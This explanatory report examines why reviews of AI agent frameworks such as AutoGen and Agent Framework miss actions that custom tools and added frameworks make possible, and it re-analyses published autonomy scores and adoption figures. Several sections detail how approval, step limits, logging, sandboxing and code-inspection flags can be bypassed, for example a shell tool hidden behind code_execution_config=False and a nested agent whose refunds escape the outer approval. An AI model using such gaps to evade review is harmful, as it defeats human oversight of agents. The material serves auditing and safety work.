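# Custom tools and added frameworks in AI agents: what a review of the base framework misses

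## How agent frameworks and tools work, and what a framework review covers

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model alone only produces text, so it needs other code to look up an order, edit a file or send money. NIST (2026), the US government's standards agency, included both parts in the definition it gave in a request for information, which requires at least one generative model and "scaffolding software that equips the model with tools".

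Developers at first wrote that code by hand. Many now start from an agent framework, which *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes as a toolkit or library that supplies standard components and orchestration (the logic that determines which step runs next). The study reports more than 100 open-source frameworks on GitHub, a code-hosting site. LangChain, one of the earliest, links model calls and other components into chains. AutoGen, from Microsoft, treats a task as a conversation among several agents. According to KDnuggets' *Building Agentic AI Systems with Microsoft's Agent Framework*, Microsoft's newer library, Agent Framework, appeared in October 2025 and extends both AutoGen and Semantic Kernel, another Microsoft library.

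A review of an agent framework may not cover everything that applications built on it can do. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers write custom tools and add other frameworks, either of which can enable actions that the base framework does not provide. Frameworks are still attractive to review because their code is open and many applications depend on them. AutoGen, for example, had over 2,300 dependents on GitHub when the same researchers scored ten AutoGen applications from their source code.

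### One tool call, step by step

A tool is a function, such as a search, a database query or a payment, that the surrounding software can run when the model outputs a request for it. The developer guides *Function calling*, from OpenAI, and *How tool use works*, from Anthropic, describe nearly the same sequence of steps for calling a tool, and a framework automates most of them.

1. The developer writes a function and registers it under a name, with a description in plain language and a list of parameters (the values the function needs, such as a city or an order number).
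2. The application sends the user's message to the model together with the name, description and parameters of each tool. The body of the function, meaning the lines that do the work, stays behind.
3. The model either answers or returns a structured request, which contains the name of a tool and values for its parameters.
4. The framework reads the request and runs the function with those values. Any effect on the outside world happens here.
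5. The framework sends the function's output back to the model as further text. The model may then request another tool, and the loop goes on until it returns an answer instead.

The model therefore runs nothing itself, and it never receives the code of the tool it requests. An example in Microsoft's AutoGen documentation unintentionally shows why this matters. A function named `get_stock_price`, with the description "Get the stock price," returns a random number between 10 and 200. When asked about Nvidia's share price on June 1, 2024, the sample agent replies that it was approximately $179.46. A comment in the code marks the function as a demonstration for readers of the page, but the model did not receive that comment. A tool's name and description are the developer's claims about its code, and an auditor who reads only those has no more information about the tool than the model receives.

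Anthropic runs the code for web search and a few other tools on its own servers, and the application only enables the tool and reads the result. The developer's application runs all other tools. Anthropic says that user-defined tools account for "the vast majority of tool-use traffic", but it gives no figure. By that account, most tool use relies on code that Anthropic neither wrote nor runs. This doesn't show how many tools a framework review would miss, because a search tool that ships with LangChain presumably looks the same to Anthropic as one the developer wrote.

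### From the base framework to the assembled agent

The base framework is the main library an application is built on, as its makers publish it. It includes some tools, such as the one in Microsoft's AutoGen that runs Python code. A custom tool is one that the application's developer wrote. The tool list for Microsoft's Agent Framework includes ready-made tools for web search and file search, as well as "function tools", which it describes as custom code that agents can call. It also shows how to turn an agent with its own tools into a tool for another agent, so that one entry in the outer agent's tool list can represent many actions.

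An added framework is a second agent library in the same application. Microsoft's *autogen_ext.tools.langchain* documents an adapter, a small class that lets an AutoGen agent call a LangChain tool. One example wraps a Python interpreter. Another wraps every tool in a LangChain toolkit for SQL databases, using a single line of code that does not name the tools. Someone reading the application's code would have to look in LangChain's code to learn which tools the agent had gained.

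A framework's safeguards also do not always apply to tools from other frameworks. Pydantic's *Third-Party Tools*, a page on Pydantic AI, warns that the framework does not validate the arguments for LangChain tools. The model has to supply arguments in the right form, and the LangChain tool has to raise an error if they are wrong. A reviewer who correctly noted that Pydantic AI checks arguments therefore could not assume that it does so for these tools.

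Developers can also connect tools that other people wrote. For example, they can add MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents over an open standard called the Model Context Protocol, or skills, which are installable packages of written instructions, often with scripts.

The assembled agent is everything that is deployed together: the model, the base framework, the custom and outside tools, any added frameworks, the settings and the credentials. Its action space is the set of actions it can take, whether or not it ever takes them. Frameworks deliberately leave much of this for the developer to decide. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) contrast them with ready-made agents such as OpenClaw, which comes with its tools and runs with all the privileges of the user who installs it. A framework is a library, and the developer who imports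 it decides what privileges the finished program has. Microsoft likewise says in its safety guidance for Agent Framework that it shares responsibility for security with application developers, who have to validate inputs and configure the tools.

### What a framework review establishes

A framework review covers only the base framework's code, built-in tools, settings and defaults. Done well, it puts a bound on the actions an agent can take through those parts. The assembled agent may lack some of these actions, because the developer never registered the tools for them. It may also have many others, which come from custom tools, outside tools and added frameworks, or become possible only when several components, including the framework's own, work together. Reviewing the framework's code more carefully will not reveal either difference, because the missing information is in other files.

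A custom tool can add access that F lacks, even when the framework can run code that the model writes, as many can. Cihon and colleagues rate code execution as permitting arbitrary actions, but a program that runs in a container (an environment closed off from the rest of the machine) and holds no payment credential cannot pay anyone, however well the model writes it. A custom tool can supply that credential. Code execution therefore lets F include a very wide range of programs but leaves their access quite narrow, and the actions that matter financially to a business often require more access.

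Risky combinations are harder to find because no single file contains them. For example, a tool that reads customers' emails and a tool that makes payments may each be harmless alone. But Microsoft explains in its account of prompt injection that the model cannot tell the developer's instructions from instructions that arrive inside data, so a sentence in an email can influence a payment. *AgentLens* (2026), which proposes a method for auditing agents, attributes their risks more to interactions among prompts, tools, files and configurations than to isolated flaws. Zhang and colleagues, who examine the code that joins the parts of an agent, similarly argue that an agent can be unsafe even when every component is correct, for example when a harmless skill runs its setup script before the permission check.

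### A refund tool on a reviewed framework

In a hypothetical online shop, a developer builds a customer-service agent on a framework that has passed a review. At first the agent only searches the help pages and answers questions. Then the developer adds a custom tool, `issue_refund`, with two parameters, an order number and an amount. The function, perhaps fifteen lines long, reads a secret key for the shop's payment account and sends an instruction to the payment company. OpenAI lists issuing refunds among its first examples of what a tool might do.

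Nobody has changed the framework, so every statement in its review is still true of the framework. The statements below are the kind such a review would contain, and several resemble what Cihon and colleagues report about AutoGen.

| Statement in the framework review | How far it describes the shop's agent |
|---|---|
| No built-in tool moves money. | It no longer does. The agent can now pay refunds. |
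| Code that the model writes runs in a container by default. | It holds for such code if the developer kept the default. The refund function is the developer's code and runs in the application itself. |
| The framework can hold a tool call until a person approves it. | It holds only if the developer switched approval on for this function. |
| The framework checks arguments against the parameter list. | It holds, but a check that the amount is a number does not compare it with the price of the order. |
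| A conversation ends after ten rounds. | It holds, but a model may request several calls in one round, so ten rounds can mean more than ten refunds. |
| The framework logs each tool call with its input and output. | It holds for the call. What happened to the money is in the payment company's records. |

Only the first statement is now clearly wrong about the agent. The others are misleading in a less obvious way, because they still seem to describe protections. For example, moving the refund function into AutoGen's container would not help much. The container keeps code from altering the machine it runs on, but it has internet access by default, which is all the function needs to issue a refund once the key is in the container.

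The approval row covers human approval, the safeguard most people would choose. In Agent Framework, the developer sets it separately for each function. Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals* shows two weather tools, and the agent stops to ask only before using the one set to `approval_mode="always_require"`. Dev Leader's *Tool Approval and Human-in-the-Loop in Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026), a developer's blog post, states that the framework resolves function calls automatically by default. In a comment in its own sample code, Microsoft tells developers to require approval in production. A review of the framework could not have recorded whether the shop's developer followed that advice, because the setting is in one line of the shop's code.

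Small choices in the function change the action space substantially. OpenAI advises developers not to have the model fill in values the application already has. In its example, `submit_refund()` takes no parameters, and the application's code supplies the order number. If a shop's code also looks up the price, the agent can refund only the current customer's order. An agent that fills in both the order number and the amount can attempt to refund any order for any amount. In NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, workshop participants suggested sorting tools by properties such as whether a tool can write or only read, and whether its effects are reversible. The page adds that sorting tools by risk will depend on deployment conditions.

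If the key gives access to the whole payment account, only the function's fifteen lines limit its use to refunds. If the developer also turns off the container, code that the model writes might read the same key and do anything the payment company permits, which neither change alone would let the agent do.

### Inspecting, testing and recording

"Framework review" names a scope. How the reviewer looks is a separate choice, and there are three usual ways.

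Code inspection means judging an agent by reading its source code without running it. An inspector with the shop's code would find the refund function, the key, the missing limit on the amount and the approval setting. Cihon and colleagues favour the method because it is cheap, carries no risk of harm and extends to large numbers of agents, but they concede that it misses behaviour that emerges only in use. How much it catches depends heavily on what the inspector looks for. Zhang and colleagues wrote agent-specific rules for two automatic code scanners and tested them on 217 publicly disclosed flaws in OpenClaw that they had not used in writing the rules. The scanners found 66.8% and 75.1% of the flaws, compared with 21.7% and 13.8% with existing rule sets. However, those flaws were already known, and on live code the new rules raised so many false alarms that people had to sort through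 them by hand. The taxonomy behind the rules also leaves out failures that arise only at run time or depend on the model's judgement. *AgentLens* points out that code may also contain a weakness that no actual run of the agent can trigger.

A run-time test means running the agent on set tasks and observing what it does. With a test account at the payment company, a tester could learn whether a persistent customer can talk the agent into refunding the same order twice, which reading the code cannot settle. The results cover only the tasks the tester thought of, so even after a hundred conversations without a wrongful refund, the agent could still issue one. What the test shows also depends on what the tester measures. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cautions that an agent's task completion rate does not show whether it avoided unauthorised side effects.

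A run-time record is the log that the software keeps while the deployed agent serves real customers. It shows real use, which the other two methods can only anticipate, but only after the money has gone. It also contains only what someone arranged to store. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, researchers replayed existing agent logs through a program that checks rules about the order of events. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the program could do little more than flag risky types of action. A rule such as "no refund before approval" could not have been checked on most of them. Agno's *Approval Team*, a page from the documentation of another agent framework, warns that even when an approval is recorded, the audit record does not establish that the tool's code ran or that a real person made the decision.

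## The AutoGen study: ten applications scored from their source code

In February 2025, Cihon and colleagues published a pilot study that rated the autonomy of ten AutoGen applications without running any of them. The researchers worked at GitHub, Microsoft, the University of Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI, and one had co-written the original AutoGen paper. They define autonomy as a system's ability to carry out decisions without human oversight. They divide it into impact, which depends on what the system can do and where it runs, and oversight, which depends on how much people direct and monitor it. They hoped to eventually score every open-source AutoGen application with the help of AI, so they needed signs of autonomy that a rater could find quickly in the code.

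### Five attributes and the settings that stand for them

The study scores two attributes of impact (actions and environment) and three of oversight (orchestration, human-in-the-loop and observability), each on three levels. A higher score always means more autonomy, so a higher score on observability means people can see less of what the agent does. For each level, the study lists a code flag, which is a setting or a word to search for.

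| Attribute | Search for | Lower | Middle | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | `code_execution_config` | Conversation only. The setting is `False`. | Preconfigured tools. The setting is `False` and a system message contains "execute the function". | Arbitrary actions through code execution. The code lacks `=False`. |
| Environment | `use_docker`, `browser_config` | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power. Docker is on and the browser setting is absent. | A protected container. Docker is on and the browser setting is present. | Access to the internet and the local machine. Docker is off. |
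| Orchestration | Limits on rounds or automatic replies | A fixed sequence. The limit is one or less, or the code never calls it. | Flexible but finite. The limit is above one. | Unbounded. The code sets no limit. |
| Human-in-the-loop | `human_input_mode` | Agents always consult the user (`ALWAYS`). | Agents consult the user about stopping (`TERMINATE`, or a mixture). | Agents never consult the user (`NEVER`). |
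| Observability | Words such as "log" and "display" | Dashboards or explanations for users. | Logs, caching or tracing. | No logs. |

(Docker is the software that creates AutoGen's containers. A system message is the standing instruction that a developer gives a model.)

The flags are shortcuts, and some fit the definitions poorly. An application that sets no limit on replies gets a higher score for unbounded orchestration. But in an early copy of Microsoft's AutoGen source code, an agent without its own limit still stops at a high default of 100 consecutive automatic replies.

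The flag for actions has a similar problem. Raters give a higher score when they do not find `code_execution_config=False`, because they assume code execution is then on. AG2, the community project that continues AutoGen 0.2, documents two different defaults. Code execution is off by default for the general agent class (*agentchat.conversable_agent*) and on by default for the class that stands in for the user and runs code for the other agents (*UserProxyAgent*). When the setting is missing, a rater therefore has to know which class and version the developer used to tell whether code execution is on.

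A search of the source code can also miss the Docker setting. Microsoft's *Code execution in docker* (2024) explains that a developer can switch the container off for all agents by setting the environment variable `AUTOGEN_USE_DOCKER` to `False`. Developers often set such variables on the server and leave them out of the published code. An inspector would then see no override and reasonably conclude that the container was on.

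### The consensus scores

The sample consisted of the five dependent projects with the most stars (bookmarks from GitHub users) and five that the researchers considered "uniquely significant". Three of the researchers scored each application, and the paper reports the scores they agreed on.

| Application | Actions | Environment | Orchestration | Human-in-the-loop | Observability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
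| AutoGen Studio | Higher | Higher | Middle | Higher | Middle |
| Composio | Higher | Higher | Lower | Higher | Lower |
| Sibyl System | Higher | Higher | Middle | Higher | Middle |
| Dream Team | Higher | Middle | Middle | Higher | Lower |
| GraphRag_Ollama | Middle | Lower | Lower | Lower | Middle |
| AutoTx | Middle | Middle | Middle | Higher | Middle |
| Letta | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher | Lower |
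| h2oGPT | Higher | Higher | Middle | Middle | Lower |
| Langflow | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| GPT-Academic | Higher | Higher | Higher | Lower | Middle |

The paper's text and table disagree on observability. According to the text, no application scored lower on actions or observability, but the table lists five of the ten as lower on observability and none as higher. The table is probably right, because it fits the researchers' explanation of the result. They attribute it to the openness of open-source developers, who tend to keep logs, which would explain why no application scored higher but not why none scored lower.

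Some of the human-in-the-loop scores do not follow from the flags either. Cihon and colleagues describe Dream Team, which develops software, and GraphRag_Ollama, which answers questions from documents, as each having one agent that involves a person and others that work without one. Under the flags, that mixture gets a middle score, but the consensus was higher for Dream Team and lower for GraphRag_Ollama. The raters evidently used judgement as well as the flags, which may well have improved the scores but makes them harder for others to reproduce.

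Platforms are also hard to score. AutoGen Studio and Composio let users build their own agents and choose whether code runs inside a container. A platform's score describes what the platform permits, but the tools a particular agent has are found in its user's project. The researchers suggest that later work should treat platforms and finished applications separately.

GraphRag_Ollama is a better case for studying custom tools because it has a definite purpose. The Chinese site ATYUN has reposted code that appears to belong to it. In that code, the user's stand-in has `code_execution_config=False`, and another agent has a system message beginning "Only execute the function query_graphRAG". These two lines match the flag for a middle score almost word for word. That score is sensible if the function only looks things up, but to confirm that, an inspector would have to read the function and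 then GraphRAG, the document-search library it queries. The installation instructions, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, also require users to replace two files inside the GraphRAG package with the application's own versions, so the published version of GraphRAG is not quite the code that runs.

### A shell tool with code execution switched off

Cihon and colleagues found actions the hardest attribute to score consistently, and they say that custom tools and added frameworks complicate the scoring. The hypothetical program below, written for AutoGen 0.2, has the same settings as a cautious application, but its custom tool opens a shell, which passes typed commands to the operating system.

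```python
import subprocess
from autogen import AssistantAgent, UserProxyAgent, register_function

def run_command(command: str) -> str:
    result = subprocess.run(command, shell=True,
                            capture_output=True, text=True)
    return result.stdout + result.stderr

assistant = AssistantAgent(
    "assistant",
    llm_config=llm_config,
    system_message="To check the server, execute the function run_command.",
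)
worker = UserProxyAgent(
    "worker",
    human_input_mode="NEVER",
    code_execution_config=False,
)
register_function(run_command, caller=assistant, executor=worker,
                  name="run_command", description="Check the server.")
```

A rater who searches for the flags finds `code_execution_config=False` and the words "execute the function", and gives a middle score, the level for preconfigured tools that perform specific actions. But `run_command` passes any text the model writes to the shell. The model could delete files, install software or write and run a Python program, even though `code_execution_config=False` appears to prevent it from running code. The permissions of the account that runs the application determine what the agent can do.

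The score could be even lower if the developer wrote "use run_command" in the system message. The phrase in the middle flag would then be missing, leaving only the `False`, and a rater who applied the flags literally would score an agent with a shell as capable of conversation only. A rater who read the function's body would presumably choose a higher level, the one defined as arbitrary actions. Three careful raters could therefore give this program three different scores, depending on how much of the code each one read.

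The Docker setting would probably not confine the tool to a container. In AutoGen 0.2.8, in January 2024, Microsoft made containers the default for running code that agents generate. AutoGen starts a container, runs the new code in it and shuts it down. In AG2's reference, `use_docker` belongs to `code_execution_config`, while registered functions have a separate setting called `function_map`. Microsoft's early source code also has one routine that replies to blocks of code and another that replies to function calls. When code execution is off, that source code returns no value for `use_docker`.

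Later AutoGen documentation from Microsoft keeps the same separation. Its example of the built-in Python tool includes a Docker executor, while its example of a custom tool wraps an ordinary function without one. Neither Microsoft nor AG2 explicitly states in these documents that a registered function runs in the application's own process, but Python functions normally do, and the settings and examples are consistent with that.

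This also affects the environment score. `code_execution_config` is either `False` or a set of options that includes `use_docker`, so an agent with code execution off has no Docker option to inspect. Yet GraphRag_Ollama and AutoTx, the two applications with middle scores on actions, have environment scores of lower and middle, which require the Docker flag to be on. The raters may have relied on another agent in the same application or on something other than the flag. In the shell example, a rater who assumed the default applied would record a constrained environment for a tool that runs directly on the server.

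Developers can put a tool inside a container. In one example from AG2, a function for shell scripts passes each script to the agent's code executor, so the container setting applies to it. (The example then appears to register the neighbouring Python function under the name "sh" with a description about shell scripts, so that the name and description don't match the code.) A developer can also run the whole application in a container. AutoGen then does not start another one, and the custom tools run inside the existing container too. An auditor would usually have to look for that container in the deployment files.

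### What the agreement figures can show

The researchers measured how consistently the three raters scored with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that corrects agreement for chance. The correction matters because raters who all choose "higher" most of the time will often agree even if they barely look at the code. The formula is

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the observed agreement, the share of pairs of raters who gave the same score, averaged over the applications. An application contributes 1 if all three raters agree and one third if only two agree, because then only one of the three pairs matches. Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, calculated by squaring the share of all ratings at each level and adding the squares. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

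Cihon and colleagues report an overall kappa of 0.64. By attribute, kappa was 0.67 for orchestration, 0.65 for human-in-the-loop, 0.60 for environment, 0.47 for observability and 0.30 for actions. They count the last three as below "substantial" agreement, which begins at 0.61 on the usual scale. They attribute the low agreement on actions to custom tools and additional frameworks. For environment, they point out that an agent in a container may still reach other systems through API calls (requests that one program sends to another). For observability, they note that raters struggled to distinguish developer logs from information users could use.

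The explanation for actions is plausible, as the shell example suggests, but a kappa of 0.30 is weak evidence for it. Eight of the ten applications received a final rating of "higher" on actions, and two received "middle". If the individual ratings had the same 80/20 split, chance agreement would be 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A kappa of 0.30 would then mean that the raters agreed in 0.68 + 0.30 × 0.32 = 77.6% of pairs, roughly what they would reach by being unanimous on six or seven applications and splitting two to one on the rest. If the ratings had been spread evenly over three levels, the same agreement would have given a kappa of 0.66, higher than the study's overall figure.

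The same calculation works for the other attributes. The last column below is an estimate from the published kappas and consensus scores and does not appear in the paper.

| Attribute | Lower / middle / higher | Chance agreement | Published kappa | Implied observed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | 2 / 5 / 3 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 80% |
| Human-in-the-loop | 2 / 1 / 7 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 84% |
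| Environment | 1 / 2 / 7 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 82% |
| Observability | 5 / 5 / 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 74% |
| Actions | 0 / 2 / 8 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 78% |

On this estimate, the raters agreed on actions about as often as on orchestration, and more often than on observability, so most of the gap between 0.67 and 0.30 comes from the lopsided scores. The lopsided scores explain less of the gap between the kappas for environment (0.60) and actions (0.30). If the raters had agreed on actions as often as on environment, kappa for actions would have been about 0.43. The lopsided scores therefore account for a little over half of that gap, and the rest comes from the raters agreeing less often on actions.

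The estimate treats the consensus scores as individual ratings. Raters who later settled on an 80/20 split may have started closer to 70/30, which would lower the implied agreement on actions to 71%, below the figure for observability. As a rough check, pooling all fifty consensus scores and applying the overall kappa of 0.64 gives an implied agreement of 78%, close to the 79% average across the five rows. The approximation seems reasonable for the study as a whole, but this check doesn't confirm the figure for actions alone.

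Pooling also helps explain why the overall kappa is so much higher than the average of the five attribute kappas, which is 0.54. The raters used the levels more evenly across all fifty scores than within single attributes, so chance agreement falls to 0.38. If the researchers did pool the ratings, the raters got credit for knowing that agents usually score high on actions and never do on observability, which is easier than finding the exceptional application within one attribute.

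With only ten applications, a single disagreement also has a large effect on kappa. Under the 80/20 assumption, changing one application from unanimous to two against one lowers kappa by about 0.21. That is more than the 0.17 gap between observability and actions, so the ranking of those two is not very reliable.

An agreement of 0.30 is still not a good result. If nearly every agent can run code, raters mainly need to identify the few that cannot, and their agreement on that was not much better than chance. They may have disagreed because of custom tools, because the default for code execution varies between AutoGen's classes, or because a platform such as Composio has no single correct score. Separating these explanations would require each rater's original scores and reasons, and a comparison of applications with and without custom tools.

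The objection to the flag does not depend on kappa. If all three raters had followed the flags strictly, they would have agreed perfectly about the shell program and been wrong. A more precise scoring manual could raise agreement without improving the scores, unless it also required raters to read the tools.

### Composio's override and the argument about defaults

The researchers' one policy lesson from the pilot is that a framework's defaults matter because developers keep them. They report that developers readily used AutoGen's default arrangements for human oversight and that most defaults carried over consistently. The main exception they name is Composio, which supplies agents with tools for outside services. Its repository repeatedly ran agents' code outside the Docker container. They suggest that scoring at a larger scale could inform proposals for responsible defaults. One change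 to AutoGen's defaults could reach the thousands of projects that depend on it.

The published scores only partly support this argument. Seven of the ten applications scored higher on environment, and the flag for that level is `use_docker=False`, the opposite of the default since January 2024. Some may have used an older version of AutoGen, and platforms may have left the choice open. Even so, Composio seems unlikely to be the only exception on Docker.

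The reason may be that AutoGen 0.2.8 stops with an error if Docker is not running, so an example that keeps the default will fail for many people who try it. The quick-start example in a copy of the README from AG2 also sets `use_docker` to `False`. Developers who start from that example override the default in their first program, perhaps without thinking about it.

Composio's override remains in its current guide, *AutoGen*, which sets `use_docker` to `False` and `human_input_mode` to `NEVER` in an example that asks the agent to send an email. Socket's *composio-autogen*, a listing of an earlier version of the package, contains the same two settings. A single line in that listing registers Composio's GitHub tools as a group. According to the instructions, developers can also restrict the agent to particular actions, such as creating an issue, "to enhance security and focus".

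But the Docker setting is for code that the model writes, while a Composio tool sends the email. The example does not seem to need code execution. If Composio replaced the override with `code_execution_config=False`, its server would be safer and the flags would no longer raise its score on actions, but the agent would still send the email without asking anyone.

The argument of Cihon and colleagues needs a qualification, because a default protects only what it covers. Running generated code in a container by default is worthwhile, but it doesn't affect custom tools. A default that covered them would have to apply to the tool call itself, for example by requiring a person to approve it.

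### AutoGen's successors and tool approval

Microsoft has since put AutoGen in maintenance mode. VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern* quotes the company as saying that AutoGen will still get bug fixes and security patches, but no investment in new features. Microsoft published a release candidate of the successor, Agent Framework, on February 19 (Microsoft, 2026) and version 1.0 on April 3, promising stable interfaces and long-term support (Microsoft, 2026).

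The older design also survives in AG2, which Composio's package now runs on, and the study's flags still apply to applications of that kind. In Agent Framework, by contrast, code execution is one type of tool in the list that the developer passes to the agent. No single setting is equivalent to `code_execution_config` in the study, so an inspector would have to read that list and each function on it. Cihon and colleagues intended to extend their method to other frameworks, and each would need its own flags.

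Agent Framework's approval setting applies to custom tools. According to Microsoft, it also covers tools hosted by a model provider and calls to MCP servers, and it works wherever the application's own client runs the tools. In the shell example, a developer could require approval for `run_command` even though it runs outside any container, but they would have to turn the setting on, as with the shop's refund tool.

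Approval also depends on code the developer writes around the agent. In Microsoft's tutorial, an agent that needs approval ends its run and returns a request containing the function's name and arguments. The application has to show the request to someone and start a new run with the answer. The tutorial's sample loop sets `user_approval = True` instead of asking anyone, with a comment marking where actual user input should go. An application that kept that line could set `approval_mode="always_require"` on every tool and still approve every call.

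Even when a real person approves a call, the request shows them only the function's name and arguments. For `run_command`, the argument is the shell command itself, so the person can read what the model proposes to run. If the developer had instead put the commands inside a function called `clean_up()` that takes no arguments, the person would see only the name.

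## Applications that combine several frameworks

Cihon and colleagues named added frameworks and custom tools as a reason that their raters disagreed about actions. In December 2025, Wang and colleagues reported that 96% of the most popular agent projects in their GitHub sample use two or more "agent-related frameworks", but the paper's own counts don't match that figure. If the figure is right, a review of one framework will rarely cover a whole agent.

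### Testing the 96%

The researchers searched GitHub for projects with "agent" and at least one of "AI", "LLM" or "assistant" in the name or description. They kept 1,575 that met minimum levels of documentation and popularity. They identified frameworks from topic tags, which a project's owner adds by hand, and used the ten most frequent framework tags as the study's list. They checked the tags against `requirements.txt` and `package.json`, two files where a project can declare the libraries it needs.

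The paper's table lists LangChain in 105 projects, LangGraph in 26, AutoGen in 22, CrewAI in 19 and LlamaIndex in 12. The other five frameworks (Swarm, BabyAGI, Camel, Semantic Kernel and MetaGPT) add 15, for a total of 199.

The 96% refers to the quarter of projects with the most stars, which is about 394 projects. Roughly 378 of them would have to use at least two frameworks each, for a total of at least 756 occurrences in that quarter alone. The table has 199 for the whole dataset. LangChain accounts for 105 of those, and any project that combines two of the ten frameworks must use at least one besides LangChain, so at most 94 projects could combine them. Even if all 94 were in the top quarter, they would make up only 24% of it.

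The paper does not explain the difference. The researchers may have counted more frameworks for the 96%, but the sentence that gives the figure refers to a heat map of the same ten. The table may count only tags, while the 96% also includes dependencies that owners never tagged. That is plausible, although the paper calls the table's counts "actual adoption" and gives no separate result for the dependency check. Or the 96% may describe a narrower group, because the method section mentions "focusing on multi-tagged repositories". A share near 100% would be unsurprising among projects selected for having several tags.

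The figures may not all come from the same date, since the text gives LangGraph 9,600 stars and the table gives it 20,600. The list counts LangChain and LangGraph separately, although the researchers describe LangGraph as tightly coupled to LangChain. They also acknowledge that tags and dependency files can miss some real use.

*Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, found that none was built on LangChain, AutoGen, CrewAI or another widely used framework. The study inspected every declared dependency and searched the code for framework imports. The nearest case was Aider, which can optionally install LlamaIndex to search its own help pages. Eleven coding agents don't represent agents in general, but the finding counts against the conclusion of Wang and colleagues that a single framework no longer meets developers' needs, because some developers use none.

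The 96% figure therefore cannot be used to estimate how many agents combine frameworks. The study is somewhat better evidence of which frameworks developers combine.

### What a second framework adds

Wang and colleagues describe two common pairings. In one, LangChain organises the steps of a task while LlamaIndex indexes documents and retrieves the relevant passages. In the other, AutoGen runs a conversation among agents and LangChain connects the agents to the models, so a developer can switch from OpenAI to Anthropic without changing AutoGen's core code.

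These pairings change the action space in different ways. LlamaIndex adds documents for the agent to read, and a retrieved document may contain instructions that influence how the agent uses the tools LangChain supplies. If AutoGen uses LangChain only to call a model, LangChain may add no tools. An auditor who finds both names in a dependency file still has to check what the application imports from each.

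A second framework can also change which version of the base framework the developer installs. The study reports that CrewAI requires exact versions of some shared libraries, which often makes it incompatible with other frameworks. A developer might resolve such a conflict by installing an older release of the base framework, and a review of the current release would then describe different code from what the application runs.

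### Importing another framework's tools

LangChain tools are easy to reuse in other frameworks. DataRobot, an AI platform company, says in its guide *Add tools to agents* that most agent frameworks, including CrewAI and LangGraph, accept them without modification. Other frameworks convert them first. AG2's *LangChainInteroperability* documents a class that converts them to AG2's general tool format, and Pydantic provides a function that creates a "tool proxy" from a LangChain tool.

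Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_ext.tools.langchain._langchain_adapter* shows that AutoGen's adapter copies a LangChain tool's name, description and parameters into an AutoGen tool. The adapter then finds the tool's underlying function, which AutoGen calls directly whenever the model requests the tool. An ordinary function runs in a thread (a parallel line of execution) inside the application.

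When a developer imports LangChain's Python interpreter into AutoGen, as in one of Microsoft's examples, the code the model writes for it runs outside AutoGen's container, like the shell tool's commands. AutoGen also calls the tool's function directly, so any logging or checks that LangChain places around that function probably do not run.

AutoGen still handles the model's request for the tool, and can count the call towards its limits and record it, much as it would for a custom tool. This is no longer true when the developer imports a whole agent.

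### One call outside, twelve calls inside

In a hypothetical new version of the online shop, the customer-service agent runs on LangChain, and the developer adds an AutoGen agent to handle complaints. LangChain is the outer framework and AutoGen is the inner one. The outer agent has one tool, which starts a conversation between two AutoGen agents and returns the last message.

```python
def resolve_complaint(complaint: str) -> str:
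    """Resolve a customer's complaint."""
    result = worker.initiate_chat(assistant, message=complaint)
    return result.chat_history[-1]["content"]

agent = create_agent(
    model,
    tools=[resolve_complaint],
    middleware=[HumanInTheLoopMiddleware(
        interrupt_on={"resolve_complaint": True, "issue_refund": True},
    )],
    checkpointer=InMemorySaver(),
)
```

The AutoGen agents have their own tools for searching emails, looking up orders, issuing refunds and sending messages. The developer has set `human_input_mode` to `NEVER` and allowed up to 20 automatic replies.

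A customer complains about three late parcels. The outer model outputs a call to `resolve_complaint`, and an employee reads the complaint and approves the call. The AutoGen agents then search the emails twice, look up four orders, issue three refunds and send three messages. The outer log contains only one tool call, one approval and one answer, perhaps "I have refunded the late parcels." The employee approved an attempt to resolve the complaint without seeing any order number or refund amount.

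The table compares this arrangement with an imported tool, which the outer agent calls directly.

| Control | Tool imported through an adapter | Agent called as a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Step limit | The outer framework's limit applies to each call. | The inner framework's limit applies to the twelve calls. The outer framework counts one. |
| Human approval | The outer framework can hold each call. | The inner framework's setting applies to each refund. The outer framework can hold only the call that starts the agent. |
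| Logging | The outer framework can log each call. | The inner framework's logging determines whether a record of the twelve calls exists. |
| Sandboxing | The tool's own code determines where its work runs. | The inner framework's setting applies to code that its model writes. |

A developer can change some of this with extra code, for example by copying the inner agent's messages into the outer log. A container around the whole application would confine both frameworks.

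### Step limits and approvals

LangChain's agents run as graphs on LangGraph, which stops with an error when a graph uses up its maximum number of steps. LangChain's *GraphRecursionError* says developers can raise the maximum with the `recursion_limit` setting. According to a reply in *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a thread on LangChain's forum, the limit counts supersteps. A superstep is a round in which the graph runs one or more of its nodes, which are units of code. The call to `resolve_complaint` runs within one superstep, however long the AutoGen agents talk.

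The inner framework therefore needs its own limits. CrewAI, for example, offers a maximum number of attempts (`max_iter`) and a time limit (`max_execution_time`). A runaway agent can be expensive. *Agentic Frameworks for Reasoning Tasks* (Rasheed, Sami and colleagues, 2026) ran 22 frameworks on standard reasoning tests. One of them, Upsonic, cost $1,434 in a single day because it kept retrying after failing to extract answers. The steadier frameworks cost 0.14 to 0.18 cents per task, so the same money would have paid for at least 790,000 tasks. Another framework, Camel, had not finished one of the tests after 11 days. The study did not nest these frameworks inside others, but an outer agent waiting for Upsonic or Camel would have counted a single call.

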